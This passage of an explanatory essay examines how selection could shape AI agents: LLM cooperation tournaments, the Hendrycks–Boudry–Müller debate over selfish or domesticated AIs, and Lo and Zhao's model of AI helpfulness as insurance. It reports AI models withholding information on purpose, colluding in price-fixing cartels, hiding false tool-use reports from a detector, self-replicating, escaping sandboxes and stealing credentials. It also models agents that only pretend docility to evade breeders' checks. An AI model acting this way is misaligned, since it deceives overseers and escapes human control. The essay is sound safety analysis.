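In the shortest matches, Gemini grew from two copies to 16, and GPT-4o mini was extinct by the third phase. In the longer matches, both newer models cooperated more than the older ones. The newer Gemini behaved much as game theory recommends, cooperating in long matches and defecting in short ones, though Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini ruthless. GPT-4o mini came closer to having a cooperative disposition, and selection removed it where that disposition was a disadvantage. The researchers ran each tournament only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

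### Cooperation over ten generations

In these tournaments the players could not change their strategies between phases. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, let new agents learn from successful ones. Twelve agents running on the same model each wrote a strategy for a "donor game". In each round one member of a pair gave away part of its resources, and its partner received double that amount. Agents never met the same partner twice, but donors could see how generous the recipient had recently been. After 12 rounds the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

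The three models produced different results over ten generations, with five runs each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's societies became more cooperative on average, although two of the five runs did not. Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rose in some runs and then fell sharply, and GPT-4o became less generous in all five. Strategies grew more complicated in all three models, so sophistication alone didn't bring cooperation.

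The first generation's generosity seemed to matter. In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society that starts below some threshold of generosity is doomed to mutual defection, but five runs are too few to establish that such a threshold exists.

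When agents could also spend their own resources to destroy a partner's, societies of Claude agents grew richer and hardly ever punished partners this way. Societies of Gemini agents did so in 14% of encounters and grew much poorer.

It isn't clear how much of this was selection. In the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the eliminated agents in six generations, but new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read. New GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The transmission term in the Price equation may therefore account for much of the change. The donor game had no control for this, so Pilgrim and colleagues included a neutral version in their arithmetic market.

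### Newer models and larger groups

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under three styles of prompt. Populations of 12 agents, four of each attitude, then evolved until only one attitude was left. In 500 runs per condition, cooperative agents won most often for ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents won most often for the other two. Aggressive agents won at most 27% of runs, below the 33% expected by chance.

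This advantage mostly disappeared when 10% of moves flipped by accident and eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive. The aggressive attitude then won 52% to 77% of runs, close to the 67% expected by chance. It also did better when the models criticised and rewrote their strategies before the contest. In balanced populations without accidents, this raised its share of wins from 2% to 23% for Claude and from 2% to 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share rose for the other two models as well, though only from 2% to 4% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

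Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, the assistants of the 512 imitating users played group dilemmas such as the public goods game. In groups of 64, the population converged on selfish assistants, and total payoffs were low. A contributor to the common fund gets back half of its contribution in a group of four, but only 1/32 in a group of 64. The assistants also saw only how many others had cooperated, so an assistant that stopped contributing to punish a free-rider hurt everyone else too.

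*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), by contrast, made every strategy readable. One player reads the other's written strategy, then decides whether to share 60 units equally or keep them all. A language model judged what each of nine strategies would do against each of the others. The winner shared only with strategies that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that always took everything came last. The result depends on which nine strategies Glass included, but it suggests how players who can read each other's strategies could catch false cooperators. This would be harder with real agents, because an agent may not do what its prompt says and nobody can simply read its weights to find out what it will do.

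### Help that costs nothing

Some capable models fail to cooperate even when they have no reason to defect. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of a model in a simulated workplace for 20 rounds. To finish its tasks, each agent needed information that others held. Agents lost nothing by sending information, and the researchers told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

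OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the number of tasks possible with perfect cooperation, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79%. Across eight models, the correlation between capability and performance was 0.16, but with so few models, the true correlation could be strongly positive or clearly negative.

To find out why models failed, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered all requests for information, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work. When the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached 15%. The researchers conclude that o3 was withholding information, and in their private reasoning the agents often described this as a deliberate choice. The test may overstate how unwilling models are to share information. In the ordinary game o3-mini answered 95% of requests, yet it reached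 only 17% when the system made the requests, perhaps because it struggled with so many. Paying a small bonus for each truthful answer restored much of the cooperation in models that had withheld information.

### Cooperation at human expense

These experiments don't show how the agents would treat people, because all the players were programs and no human stood to gain or lose from what they did. Cooperation between agents can also work against others. In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects who cooperate leave the police without a confession. The Claude models that formed price-fixing cartels in simulated businesses were also cooperating with each other. Vallinder and Hughes leave open how to produce agents that evolve to cooperate where it benefits society but refuse to collude against human interests.

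A breeder who adds a social dilemma to an intelligence test could select for agents that are better at colluding. To detect this, the breeder would need to run a second game in which agents can earn more by cooperating at a human's expense, and measure how often they decline to do so.

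## Would selection make AIs selfish or tame?

A breeder who catches agents colluding can change the game they play or stop copying them. The best-known warning about AI evolution concerns a world without such a breeder, where competition between organisations decides which AIs spread. Hendrycks argues that this world would fill with selfish AIs. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that people are domesticating AIs, as they did dogs. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who distinguished breeder from ecosystem scenarios, answer that domestication offers much less protection when people breed for intelligence.

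### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues in steps:

1. AIs will vary, because many developers build them and users adapt them to different tasks.
2. New AIs will resemble earlier ones, because developers customise old systems, reuse data and methods, and imitate rivals.
3. Some AIs will spread further than others.
4. Competition between companies and between militaries will largely decide which ones spread, since organisations that refuse the most effective AIs will lose to those that adopt them.
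5. The most effective AIs will tend to deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints.
6. The most influential AIs will therefore be selfish.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions, which almost any line of products meets. Hendrycks's example is web browsers, which gained features, incorporated features from one another and disappeared when users left. Browsers are not generally feared, so the conclusion depends on the fourth and fifth steps.

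To support the fifth, Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AIs different rules. One company's AI must never break the law, while another's only has to avoid getting caught. The second AI can do everything the first can and can also break the law when that is profitable, so on average it should earn more and attract more imitators. This holds only if enforcement is weak, which the example assumes, since its AI risks getting caught only if the fines don't exceed the profits.

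The fourth step includes a gradual loss of oversight. Suppose an AI has followed detailed instructions to produce good advertisements for a year. Its owners save time by giving it a vague goal instead, and later a bank account and authority over other AIs. Each decision makes sense for a company with rivals. Once AIs also develop their successors, people have less influence over the next generation, and generations could pass in minutes.

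Hendrycks (2023) says only that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development" and that global coordination could prevent it. In the lecture slides for *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) goes further and calls some misalignment inevitable under natural selection.

### Selfishness without a motive

The lancet liver fluke is a parasite that needs to get from an ant into a cow. It makes the ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat it. The fluke has no plan or ill will. Flukes that happened to affect ants this way left more descendants.

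Hendrycks calls an organism's or an AI's behaviour selfish if it increases the spread of that organism's or AI's own information, often at the expense of others, and altruistic if it increases the spread of others' information at the expense of its own. Neither requires a motive. He says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job is often behaving selfishly without any intent.

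The definition avoids arguments about whether machines can want anything, but it covers much more than the everyday word "selfish" does. If people keep copying a translation program because it translates well, translating well spreads the program's own information, so the program behaves selfishly in the technical sense while helping everyone who uses it. Selection favours this kind of selfishness almost by definition. To conclude that AIs will harm people, one also has to show that harmful ways of spreading work better than helpful ones.

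Hendrycks points out that an AI can spread by being useful to its users or by only appearing useful. The second is possible whenever users can't check the AI's work.

### Why animal altruism might not extend to humans

Natural selection has also produced animals that help one another. Hendrycks considers the main mechanisms proposed to explain this (reciprocity, kin selection, group selection, and morality and reason) and doubts that they would protect humans from AIs.

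Kin selection is the easiest to express in numbers. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping can spread when

$$r\,b > c$$

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and *r* is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so helping a sibling pays if the benefit is more than twice the cost. An exact copy of an AI has a relatedness of 1 to the original, so helping it pays whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. A human shares none of the information that distinguishes one AI lineage from another, which makes *r* zero, and then no benefit to the human is large enough. Kin selection could therefore make AIs very friendly to their own copies without making them any friendlier to people.

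Reciprocity doesn't require relatedness, but each side must have something to offer. An AI that needs electricity, money or legal permission from people has a reason to treat them well, and a good reputation may bring it more partners. That reason weakens as AIs become able to get these things from one another. Researchers can formally model how much the outcome depends on what AIs still need from humans.

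Group selection favours cooperation when groups whose members help each other outcompete groups whose members don't. It would protect people only if mixed groups of humans and AIs did better than groups of AIs alone. Hendrycks expects AI-only groups to do better once AIs surpass people at nearly everything, and compares adding humans to them with adding toddlers to a jury of adults, which doesn't improve its verdicts. Reason might also lead intelligent agents to converge on moral behaviour, but followers of Hume and Kant disagree about whether it does.

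These are good reasons not to expect altruism towards humans to evolve by itself, but they have little bearing on a population in which people decide which AIs reproduce. Hendrycks's proposed remedies include designing AIs' motivations carefully and building institutions that reward cooperation. These would in effect give people back some of the control a breeder has.

### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

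In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AIs can meet Lewontin's conditions. Dogs meet these conditions too, yet thousands of years of selection have made them less dangerous to people than wolves are. In a forum post of the same title, Boudry explains that Friederich is much more worried about AI risk and that the two philosophers had spent years trying to persuade each other.

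They borrow a tool from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. He places each population in a "Darwinian space", whose axes measure properties that come in degrees, whereas Lewontin's conditions only sort populations into those that evolve by natural selection and those that don't. One axis measures how closely offspring resemble their parents, and another measures how much reproductive success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck or location. Populations that score highly on all the axes, such as bacteria evolving in the wild, are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. Others barely qualify as Darwinian, and biologists should be slower to expect the usual results from them.

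Boudry and Friederich add that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it from above. The table below applies their idea to four systems. Tierra is a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

| System | Where new variants come from | What decides which ones reproduce | Who does the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Random errors | Whatever survives and spreads | The programs themselves |
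| Arithmetic market | A language model rewriting prompts blindly | A payment rule that researchers wrote | The researchers' program |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model studying failed tests | Benchmarks that people chose | The researchers' program |
| Commercial chatbots | Engineers | Developers, customers and regulators | Companies and users |

In Tierra, a simulation of self-copying programs, selection produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, deception and arms races. A program could succeed only by leaving more copies, so any trick that helped it do so spread. A breeder of AI agents can add a condition, such as obedience, and copy only the agents that meet it. Obedience then raises fitness, so selection can make the population tame.

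On this view, a species is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* notes that house cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. It also concedes that some dog breeders select for aggression towards other animals. Domestication can therefore produce traits that breeders want but that may not be good for anyone else.

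Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing without human supervision.

### Fatter cattle and cleverer machines

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Like Boudry and Friederich, they think that control by breeders lowers the risk, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*. But they reject the comparison with farm animals, for a reason that applies directly to selecting agents for intelligence.

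Farmers have bred cattle for milk, sheep for wool and maize for larger cobs. None of these traits helps an organism escape from the farmer, so farmers can select for them over many generations and remain in charge. People breeding AIs, however, will probably select for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets humans control other animals. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes Müller and colleagues, who describe this as "closing the very gap that enables human control".

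The announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, says that selecting AI systems for intelligence will make them both more able to deceive people and escape control and more likely to do so. The first prediction is hard to dispute for any broad intelligence test, because deceiving someone takes the same skills of prediction and planning as many honest tasks. The second also depends on inclination, which an agent able to deceive may lack. Whether selection increases that inclination depends on how strongly it correlates with the ability to deceive, and nobody has measured that correlation in a population of AI agents.

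Greater ability can nevertheless change which inclinations survive. Suppose a breeder ranks agents by intelligence and also deletes any that resist human control. A tenth of the agents only pretend to be docile. Because they ignore inconvenient restrictions, they score a little higher and would leave 10% more copies than the others if nobody caught them. If the breeder catches a share *s* of them in every generation, the ratio of pretenders to docile agents is multiplied each time by

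$$1.1 \times (1 - s)$$

The breeder wins if this number is below 1, which requires catching more than about 9% of the pretenders per generation.

| Share of pretenders caught per generation | Pretenders after 10 generations | After 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% | almost none |
| 20% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 15% | 50% |
| 0% | 22% | 93% |

The figures are invented, and the model assumes a large population and exact copying. But it shows how a breeder could lose control without relaxing the rules. If each generation is better at pretending, *s* falls, and once it is below 9%, pretenders spread under the same policy that used to remove them. Removing pretenders early gives only limited protection, because mutation can keep producing new ones.

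However, the breeder's abilities can improve too. Unlike a farmer, who can't use a cleverer cow to guard the herd, AI developers can use AI systems to inspect other AI systems. The gap between the agents and everything developers use to check them closes only if inspection improves more slowly than deception.

### The chess computer objection

Boudry answered Müller and colleagues several times. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) appeared in Quillette after the Brooms essay, and in July PNAS published a condensed version as a commentary, "Domesticated, not feral".

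The most direct reply to the point about cattle is the example of chess programs, which people have selected for cognitive capacity for decades. They now far outplay every grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control than before. Boudry concludes that a desire for dominance or self-preservation would arise only if someone programmed it in or thousands of generations of blind selection produced it, not simply from greater capacity.

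Chess programs show that a cognitive gain doesn't always weaken control. But a chess program gets better only at chess. It has no model of its operators or of the computer it runs on, so its gains don't make it harder to control. The worry applies to tests that reward understanding people, finding flaws in software or recognising when someone is watching. A test of general intelligence will probably include some of these skills, and a test that includes other agents rewards outwitting them. An experimenter who can accept a narrower test that leaves these skills out has a safety advantage.

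The two sides are also partly talking about different things. Müller and colleagues stress what more intelligent AIs could do, while Boudry stresses what they would be inclined to do. Both could be right if the AIs were able to escape but not inclined to.

### Judging animals and machines by their behaviour

Müller and colleagues warn in their reply in PNAS that breeders who judge AIs only by outward behaviour can miss rare failures. Suppose an agent does something catastrophic once in 10,000 tasks. A breeder who tests it on 2,000 tasks has an 82% chance of seeing no catastrophe. If users give its copies a million tasks a day, about 100 of those tasks will end in catastrophe.

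In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that breeders may not understand what goes on inside the machine, but observes that this was true of all domestication until recently. For millennia people bred dogs by their looks and behaviour without knowing about genes, and the dogs became tame.

Dog domestication is a fair precedent for traits an animal can't hide, but a weaker one for AIs that can suspect they are being tested, as some recent language models do. A wolf didn't know that its temper would decide whether it had pups, and even if it had known, it couldn't have faked a gentle temper for years. A rare fault can also do more harm in an AI than in a dog, because every copy of the AI has the fault, while a dog can harm only the people near it.

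### Does deception help an AI spread?

Boudry's other main argument is that deception by language models differs from deception by animals. A moth whose wings mimic another species deceives birds without understanding anything, but the deception helps its genes spread, because moths with better mimicry leave more descendants. According to Boudry, a deployed language model gets no such benefit. Its deceptive text imitates the people who wrote its training data, much as its declarations of love do in a romantic scene, and its future spread doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. Boudry likewise distinguishes the "goals" of animals, which are lasting drives tied to self-preservation, from those of digital systems, which are narrow and depend on context.

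Hendrycks's argument doesn't require AIs to have any more motive than a liver fluke has, so the point about goals doesn't apply to it. The point about a stake does apply, because selection can't favour deception where success at deceiving has no effect on which systems people copy.

Selecting agents for intelligence can easily create that missing link. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that hid its false reports of tool use from the detector outscored a more honest one, so it had a better chance of leaving descendants. Boudry asks for evidence that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass their deceptiveness to their offspring. One agent after two rounds of changes falls far short of that evidence, but it shows that the conditions can arise in an ordinary breeding programme.

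Boudry argues that commercial AI development instead selects against deception, because laboratories retrain models that deceive. This is true only of the deception they detect. Undetected deception may spread if it makes a model seem more useful, as with the pretenders in the lower rows of the table.

### Who controls the copying?

Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control over copying. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download, alter and share. Users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread, so Müller and colleagues think the process resembles an ecosystem more than a farm.

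Boudry replies that traditional breeding was just as decentralised. Thousands of farmers and dog owners created medieval crop varieties and dog breeds without a common plan. Having many breeders with different tastes should also make it less likely that all AIs end up with the same undesirable traits. Dogs, for example, now differ enormously.

So far the two sides agree that people decide which open models to copy and that nobody oversees all their decisions. They differ over what to call this. But Boudry's inference from variety has a weakness, because dog owners wanted different things, while nearly everyone who chooses an AI would like a more capable one. If capability is the trait that erodes control, many independent breeders can push towards the same danger. One careless breeder could also be enough if the resulting AI, unlike a badly bred dog, can copy itself widely without help.

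Müller and colleagues cite two papers on whether AIs already copy themselves without human decisions. In a 2025 paper by Pan and colleagues, AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt to do so. In a 2026 paper, language models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting flaws in the host computers. Müller and colleagues claim that such abilities make a move to the ecosystem scenario possible, but they don't present either case as a product of evolution.

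A reader of Boudry's later essay raised the Hugging Face incident as a further example. By the reader's account, OpenAI models broke out of a closed environment, stole credentials and moved their operations between public services over a weekend. Such behaviour is dangerous, but escape and copying amount to evolution only if the copies also survive and meet Lewontin's conditions. Neither side names a population of advanced AIs that has done all this outside human control. Boudry is therefore right that humans control AI reproduction now, but Müller and colleagues have evidence that this control depends less than it used to on AIs being unable to copy themselves.

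Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that regulators could use to examine the whole system around a model, not just whether the model itself is capable, biased or deceptive. To track who controls copying, regulators would need to record who can start a copy, who can alter it and who can delete it.

### What do markets reward?

Hendrycks expects markets to favour AIs with weak constraints. But Boudry and Friederich say companies, regulators and consumers all push for obedient, helpful systems, so much that some are annoyingly cautious or flattering. Boudry also cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that the race to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools.

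Müller and colleagues answer that selection continues after a model leaves the laboratory. A company may select for docility, but social media platforms then select for engagement, spammers for getting past filters, and attackers for offensive ability. Boudry accepts that such selection happens and can do harm, but he attributes the harm to human purposes, as when tobacco companies design cigarettes to be addictive. He therefore blames bad breeders rather than blind evolution.

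To predict what AIs will be like, we need to know which behaviours get an AI copied; which description is right matters little. The evidence points both ways. Sandbox escapes and unauthorised actions fell sharply between successive models in 2026, which fits Boudry's account, since developers noticed the misconduct and worked to remove it. When El and Zou trained models on audience approval, the models' sales pitches and election messages mostly became a little more deceptive as they became more popular, which fits the account of Müller and colleagues.

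These results are compatible if markets punish misconduct that customers or developers can see and reward some that they can't. The same rule would then apply to Hendrycks's lawbreaking AI and to the pretenders. If ignoring the law lets an AI spread 10% faster, but people permanently withdraw the lawbreakers they catch, lawbreaking AIs gain ground only when fewer than about 9% of them are caught in each round of copying. Even if two industries bought the same model, selection could therefore produce tame AIs in the one with good audits and cheating AIs in the one with poor audits.

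### What counts as selfish?

Much of the remaining dispute is over words. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to produce a stronger drug. Boudry considers it misleading to call such a plant selfish or manipulative. By the same reasoning, poodle genes would be manipulating people by making poodles fluffy, when the simpler explanation is that people like fluffy dogs.

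Hendrycks's definition of selfishness covers a poodle's fluffiness, because the fluffiness spreads the poodle's genes. Boudry applies the term only to creatures that blind selection has shaped to compete for themselves. They also define "Darwinian" differently. Hendrycks uses it for any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, while Boudry and Friederich reserve it for processes with little intelligent guidance. None of these definitions settles whether an AI bred for engagement would harm its users.

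Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage long shaped by selection in the wild, whereas people have controlled the evolution of AIs from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that the comparison was about regulation, since the routes by which new diseases reach humans were known in advance and stricter rules could have narrowed them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects it to be just as hard to foresee which feral AIs would cause trouble.

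They also differ over how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want regulation to start from the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry counters that applying this principle has caused deaths, for example when several countries suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused far more often. But Boudry agrees with them on banning the release of self-replicating AI agents, the policy most relevant to the ecosystem scenario.

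### If some AIs go feral

Both sides also agree that escaped AIs would be hard to eradicate. Any imperfect attempt to delete self-copying AIs would favour those best at avoiding deletion, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria to multiply. Müller and colleagues therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

They disagree about how such a contest would end. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AIs hunting the feral ones. Parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey. This comparison is reassuring only as long as AIs depend on people in a similar way. A parasite that kills every host dies too, but an AI that could run its own power stations and chip factories could survive without people. Boudry acknowledges that human hunters drove some large animals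 to extinction, but replies that feral AIs, unlike those hunters, would face intelligent opponents, the tame AIs.

Ancestry might also help, since AIs bred for docility could keep some of it after an escape. A reader of the Brooms essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they inherit traits that breeders once selected. How much docility the AIs kept would depend on how many generations passed and whether it reduced their chances of spreading. If AI generations are very short, as Hendrycks expects, it might not last long.

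Feral AIs could also be dangerous without any traits people usually call selfish. Pilgrim and colleagues list a 2026 article by Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao in *Philosophy of Science*, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous", among the warnings about uncontrolled AI evolution. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives two reasons to take this possibility seriously. The rabies virus manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself, so a harmful replicator need not be very intelligent. And AIs use some of the same resources as people, so an efficient self-copier would eventually divert resources that humans need to survive, even if it never deceived or attacked anyone.

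## When would selection favour AIs that benefit humans?

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day surpass people. He expected them to treat people kindly, because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". Machines would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. Butler added that this dependence would be complete only until machines had reproductive organs of their own. The argument doesn't seem to have reassured him, since the letter ends by urging people to destroy every machine.

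Farmers depend on sheep and still eat them, so dependence alone doesn't guarantee kindness. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) turned Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model to find out what else is needed. Humans in the model don't decide which AIs reproduce, but they can help some of them do so, which puts the model between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios central to the dispute over domestication.

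### Shared benefits and repaid ones

The individuals in the model are AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power running a copy of an AI. In every generation, an instance either helps humans, for example by running a public-health service, or spends everything it earns on making more copies. Helping costs a fraction *c* of its earnings. The trait a lineage passes on is the share of its instances that help. The model doesn't require any instance to have a motive.

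Suppose that helping humans lowers an AI lineage's growth factor (the number its size is multiplied by each generation) by 10%, but makes humans so much more productive that every lineage's growth factor rises by 20%. A lineage whose instances all help then has a growth factor 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times what it would be if nobody helped, while a lineage that never helps has one 1.2 times as high. The helpful lineage therefore shrinks by 10% relative to its rival every generation. If the two start out equal, the helpful one makes up only about 11% of the population after 20 generations. The size of the shared benefit doesn't change this result, because both lineages receive it.

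Selection can favour helping only if humans repay the instances that help more than those that don't. (Reciprocity in repeated games works for a similar reason.) One way is to reward helpful instances in ordinary times with money, data or computing power. Let *s* be the accuracy of humans' targeting, meaning that they reward a share *s* of the helpful instances and 1 − *s* of the others. If each reward is worth a fraction *B* of an instance's normal output, selection favours lineages in which every instance helps when

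$$(2s-1)\,B \ge c$$

If accuracy is 90% and the cost is 10%, the reward must be worth at least 12.5% of normal output. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with 2*s* − 1 in place of relatedness.

### Helping as insurance

Helping can also evolve without ordinary rewards. Instances of one lineage share model weights and infrastructure, so a software fault, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown can stop all of them at once. Humans then restore some of them. If they mostly restore the helpful ones, helping raises an instance's chance of being restored after a shared failure.

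The growth rate of a lineage in which a share *f* of instances help is then

$$I(f) = p\,\log\big[\,s f h_H + (1-s)(1-f)\,h_H + h_A\,\big] + (1-p)\,\log\big[\,m(1-cf)\,\big]$$

- p is the probability of a common failure in one AI generation, which lasts as long as one cycle of training and deployment.
- h_H is the number of extra copies that an instance leaves after a failure if humans restore it.
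- h_A is the number of copies that every instance leaves after a failure, with or without human help.
- m is the number of copies that a self-directed instance leaves in a normal generation. (Self-directed instances are those that don't help.)

The formula averages logarithms because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so one disaster can undo many good generations. The share of helpers that gives the fastest long-run growth is

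$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{(1-s) + h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

A negative result means no instance helps, and a result above 1 means all do. The fraction *p*/*c* is the value of insurance, which is high when failures are common and helping takes few resources. The rest of the formula subtracts the protection that a lineage gets without helping, either because humans restore the wrong instances or because the lineage can restore itself.

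For any helping to evolve, humans' accuracy must exceed

$$s_{\min} = \frac{(1-p)\,c\,(1+h_A/h_H)+p}{(1-p)\,c+2p}$$

and a lineage's capacity to restore itself, relative to what humans can do for it, must stay below

$$h_{\max} = \frac{(2s-1)\,p}{(1-p)\,c} - (1-s)$$

### A worked case

Suppose that a common failure happens once in 50 generations on average (*p* = 0.02) and that helping lowers an AI's fitness by 10% (*c* = 0.10). If humans never make mistakes and AIs can't restore themselves, the best share of helpers is 0.02/0.10 = 20%.

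Comparing three lineages over 49 normal generations and one failure shows why. A lineage without helpers grows fastest until the failure and then disappears. If every instance helps, all of them qualify for restoration, but the lineage loses a tenth of its growth in each normal generation. A lineage with 20% helpers loses only 2% of its growth in each normal generation and keeps a fifth of its instances after the failure, so it ends up about 13 times as large as the lineage in which every instance helps.

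The share of helpers falls quickly once humans make mistakes or AIs can restore themselves:

| Humans' accuracy | AIs can't restore themselves | Self-restoration 10% of human capacity | Self-restoration 20% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Helping does not evolve if the humans' accuracy is below 85.5%, even when the AIs depend completely on humans. It also does not evolve once AIs can do about 20.4% as much for themselves as humans can do for them, however accurate the humans are. Butler's proviso about machines that reproduce without people therefore sets the limit too late, because in this case selection stops favouring helping while AIs are still far worse than people at restoring AIs.

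Rarer failures make the conditions stricter. With one failure in 100 generations, the minimum accuracy rises to 91.6% and the maximum self-restoration falls to about 10%.

### How the favourable conditions erode

A lineage can use part of its output to restore itself, for instance by keeping spare hardware. Helping people also protects the lineage, and selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same output. If self-restoration gives more, the share of helpers drops straight to zero. In the worked case with perfect accuracy, the lineage still uses 2% of its output to protect itself, but this no longer benefits people.

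Dependence can also weaken without any new technology. Suppose that AIs can do 5% as much for themselves as humans can do for each of them, so about 15% of instances help. If the AI population then quadruples while humans' total capacity stays the same, each instance can expect only a quarter as much human support. AIs can now do 20% as much for themselves as humans can do for each of them, and helping almost disappears. If the AI population can keep growing without people, helping eventually disappears permanently. This applies to support that people have to divide among AIs, such as hardware or technicians' time. A software patch can serve every copy at once, and Lo and Zhao assume that kind of support in another version of the model.

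Humans may also stop checking which AIs help, because people who leave this work to others can still enjoy the benefits. In the model, if everyone benefits equally, careful evaluators have fewer descendants than free-riders and die out. They can survive if they keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only when there are enough of them. In the worked case, which assumes that everyone else restores AIs at random, at least 71% of people must be evaluators for any helping to evolve, even if all evaluators are perfectly accurate.

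This is the least realistic part of the model, because it treats careful evaluation as something people inherit. AI generations last between three months and a year, so 25 to 120 of them fit into one human generation. A government could fund evaluation through taxes, or abandon it, well before evaluators could die out. The free-rider problem is real, but its outcome will probably depend on institutions.

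People might try to make AIs helpful while they still control the copying, then relax that control later. Lo and Zhao calculate what happens if humans then restore AIs at random. If being fully helpful reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5% per AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations per human generation, the lineage's size relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation.

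The decline is slower if some helping is still advantageous. In three sets of simulations, the average share of helpers was at least 87% over the first human generation after control ended, although selection was moving it towards 48%, 38% or 20%. Getting close to those levels typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations. People who measured the AIs' behaviour soon after giving up control could therefore be far too optimistic. Lo and Zhao also show that when evaluation is imperfect, very heavy penalties can favour AIs that only appear helpful or that escape control.

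### Enough help for humans to survive

Even if selection favours some helping, humans may need more. Lo and Zhao assume that each helpful instance makes the human population grow a little faster and each self-directed instance makes it grow more slowly. The more AIs there are per person, the stronger both effects become. If there is no limit to their strength, the share of helpers that humans need is

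$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\text{harm per self-directed instance}}{\text{harm per self-directed instance} + \text{benefit per helpful instance}}$$

If a helpful instance does as much good as a self-directed one does harm, half of the instances must be helpful. In the worked case, at most 20% are, which is enough only if a helpful instance does more than four times as much good as a self-directed one does harm. If the helpful share is too low and AIs can outgrow humans without human support, the human population in the model eventually falls to zero.

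Complete dependence does offer people some protection. If AIs can't restore themselves at all and humans become too few to restore them, the next common failure shrinks or wipes out the AI population, and the remaining humans can recover. Butler was right to that extent, although the AIs in the model become fewer rather than kinder.

Chance also matters when AIs can partly restore themselves. More humans can restore more AIs, which makes helping more valuable, and more help lets the human population grow. The same feedback can run in reverse. Lo and Zhao ran one such case 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only when the common failures happened. In 52% of the runs, the share of helpers passed the level that humans needed within ten human generations. Early failures benefited people because they held back the AI population while the human population grew.

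To see how often selection produces enough help, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters, assuming no self-restoration and no ordinary rewards. Some helping evolved in 7.9% of them, and enough for humans in 2.4%. With an ordinary reward worth 20% of normal output, enough helping evolved in 36.4%. Lo and Zhao chose the parameter ranges themselves, so these figures are not probabilities of survival. But the comparison suggests that rewarding AIs for help in ordinary times works much better than relying on their need for rescue.

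### What the result depends on

Insurance works only if a lineage can have both helpful and self-directed instances in the same generation. If all its instances always act alike, selection favours either all helpers or none. In the worked case with perfect accuracy, helping then survives only while self-restoration is below about 0.6% of human capacity, compared with 20.4% when instances act independently. Copies of one AI may well behave alike, so the independence assumption needs testing before anyone relies on figures based on it.

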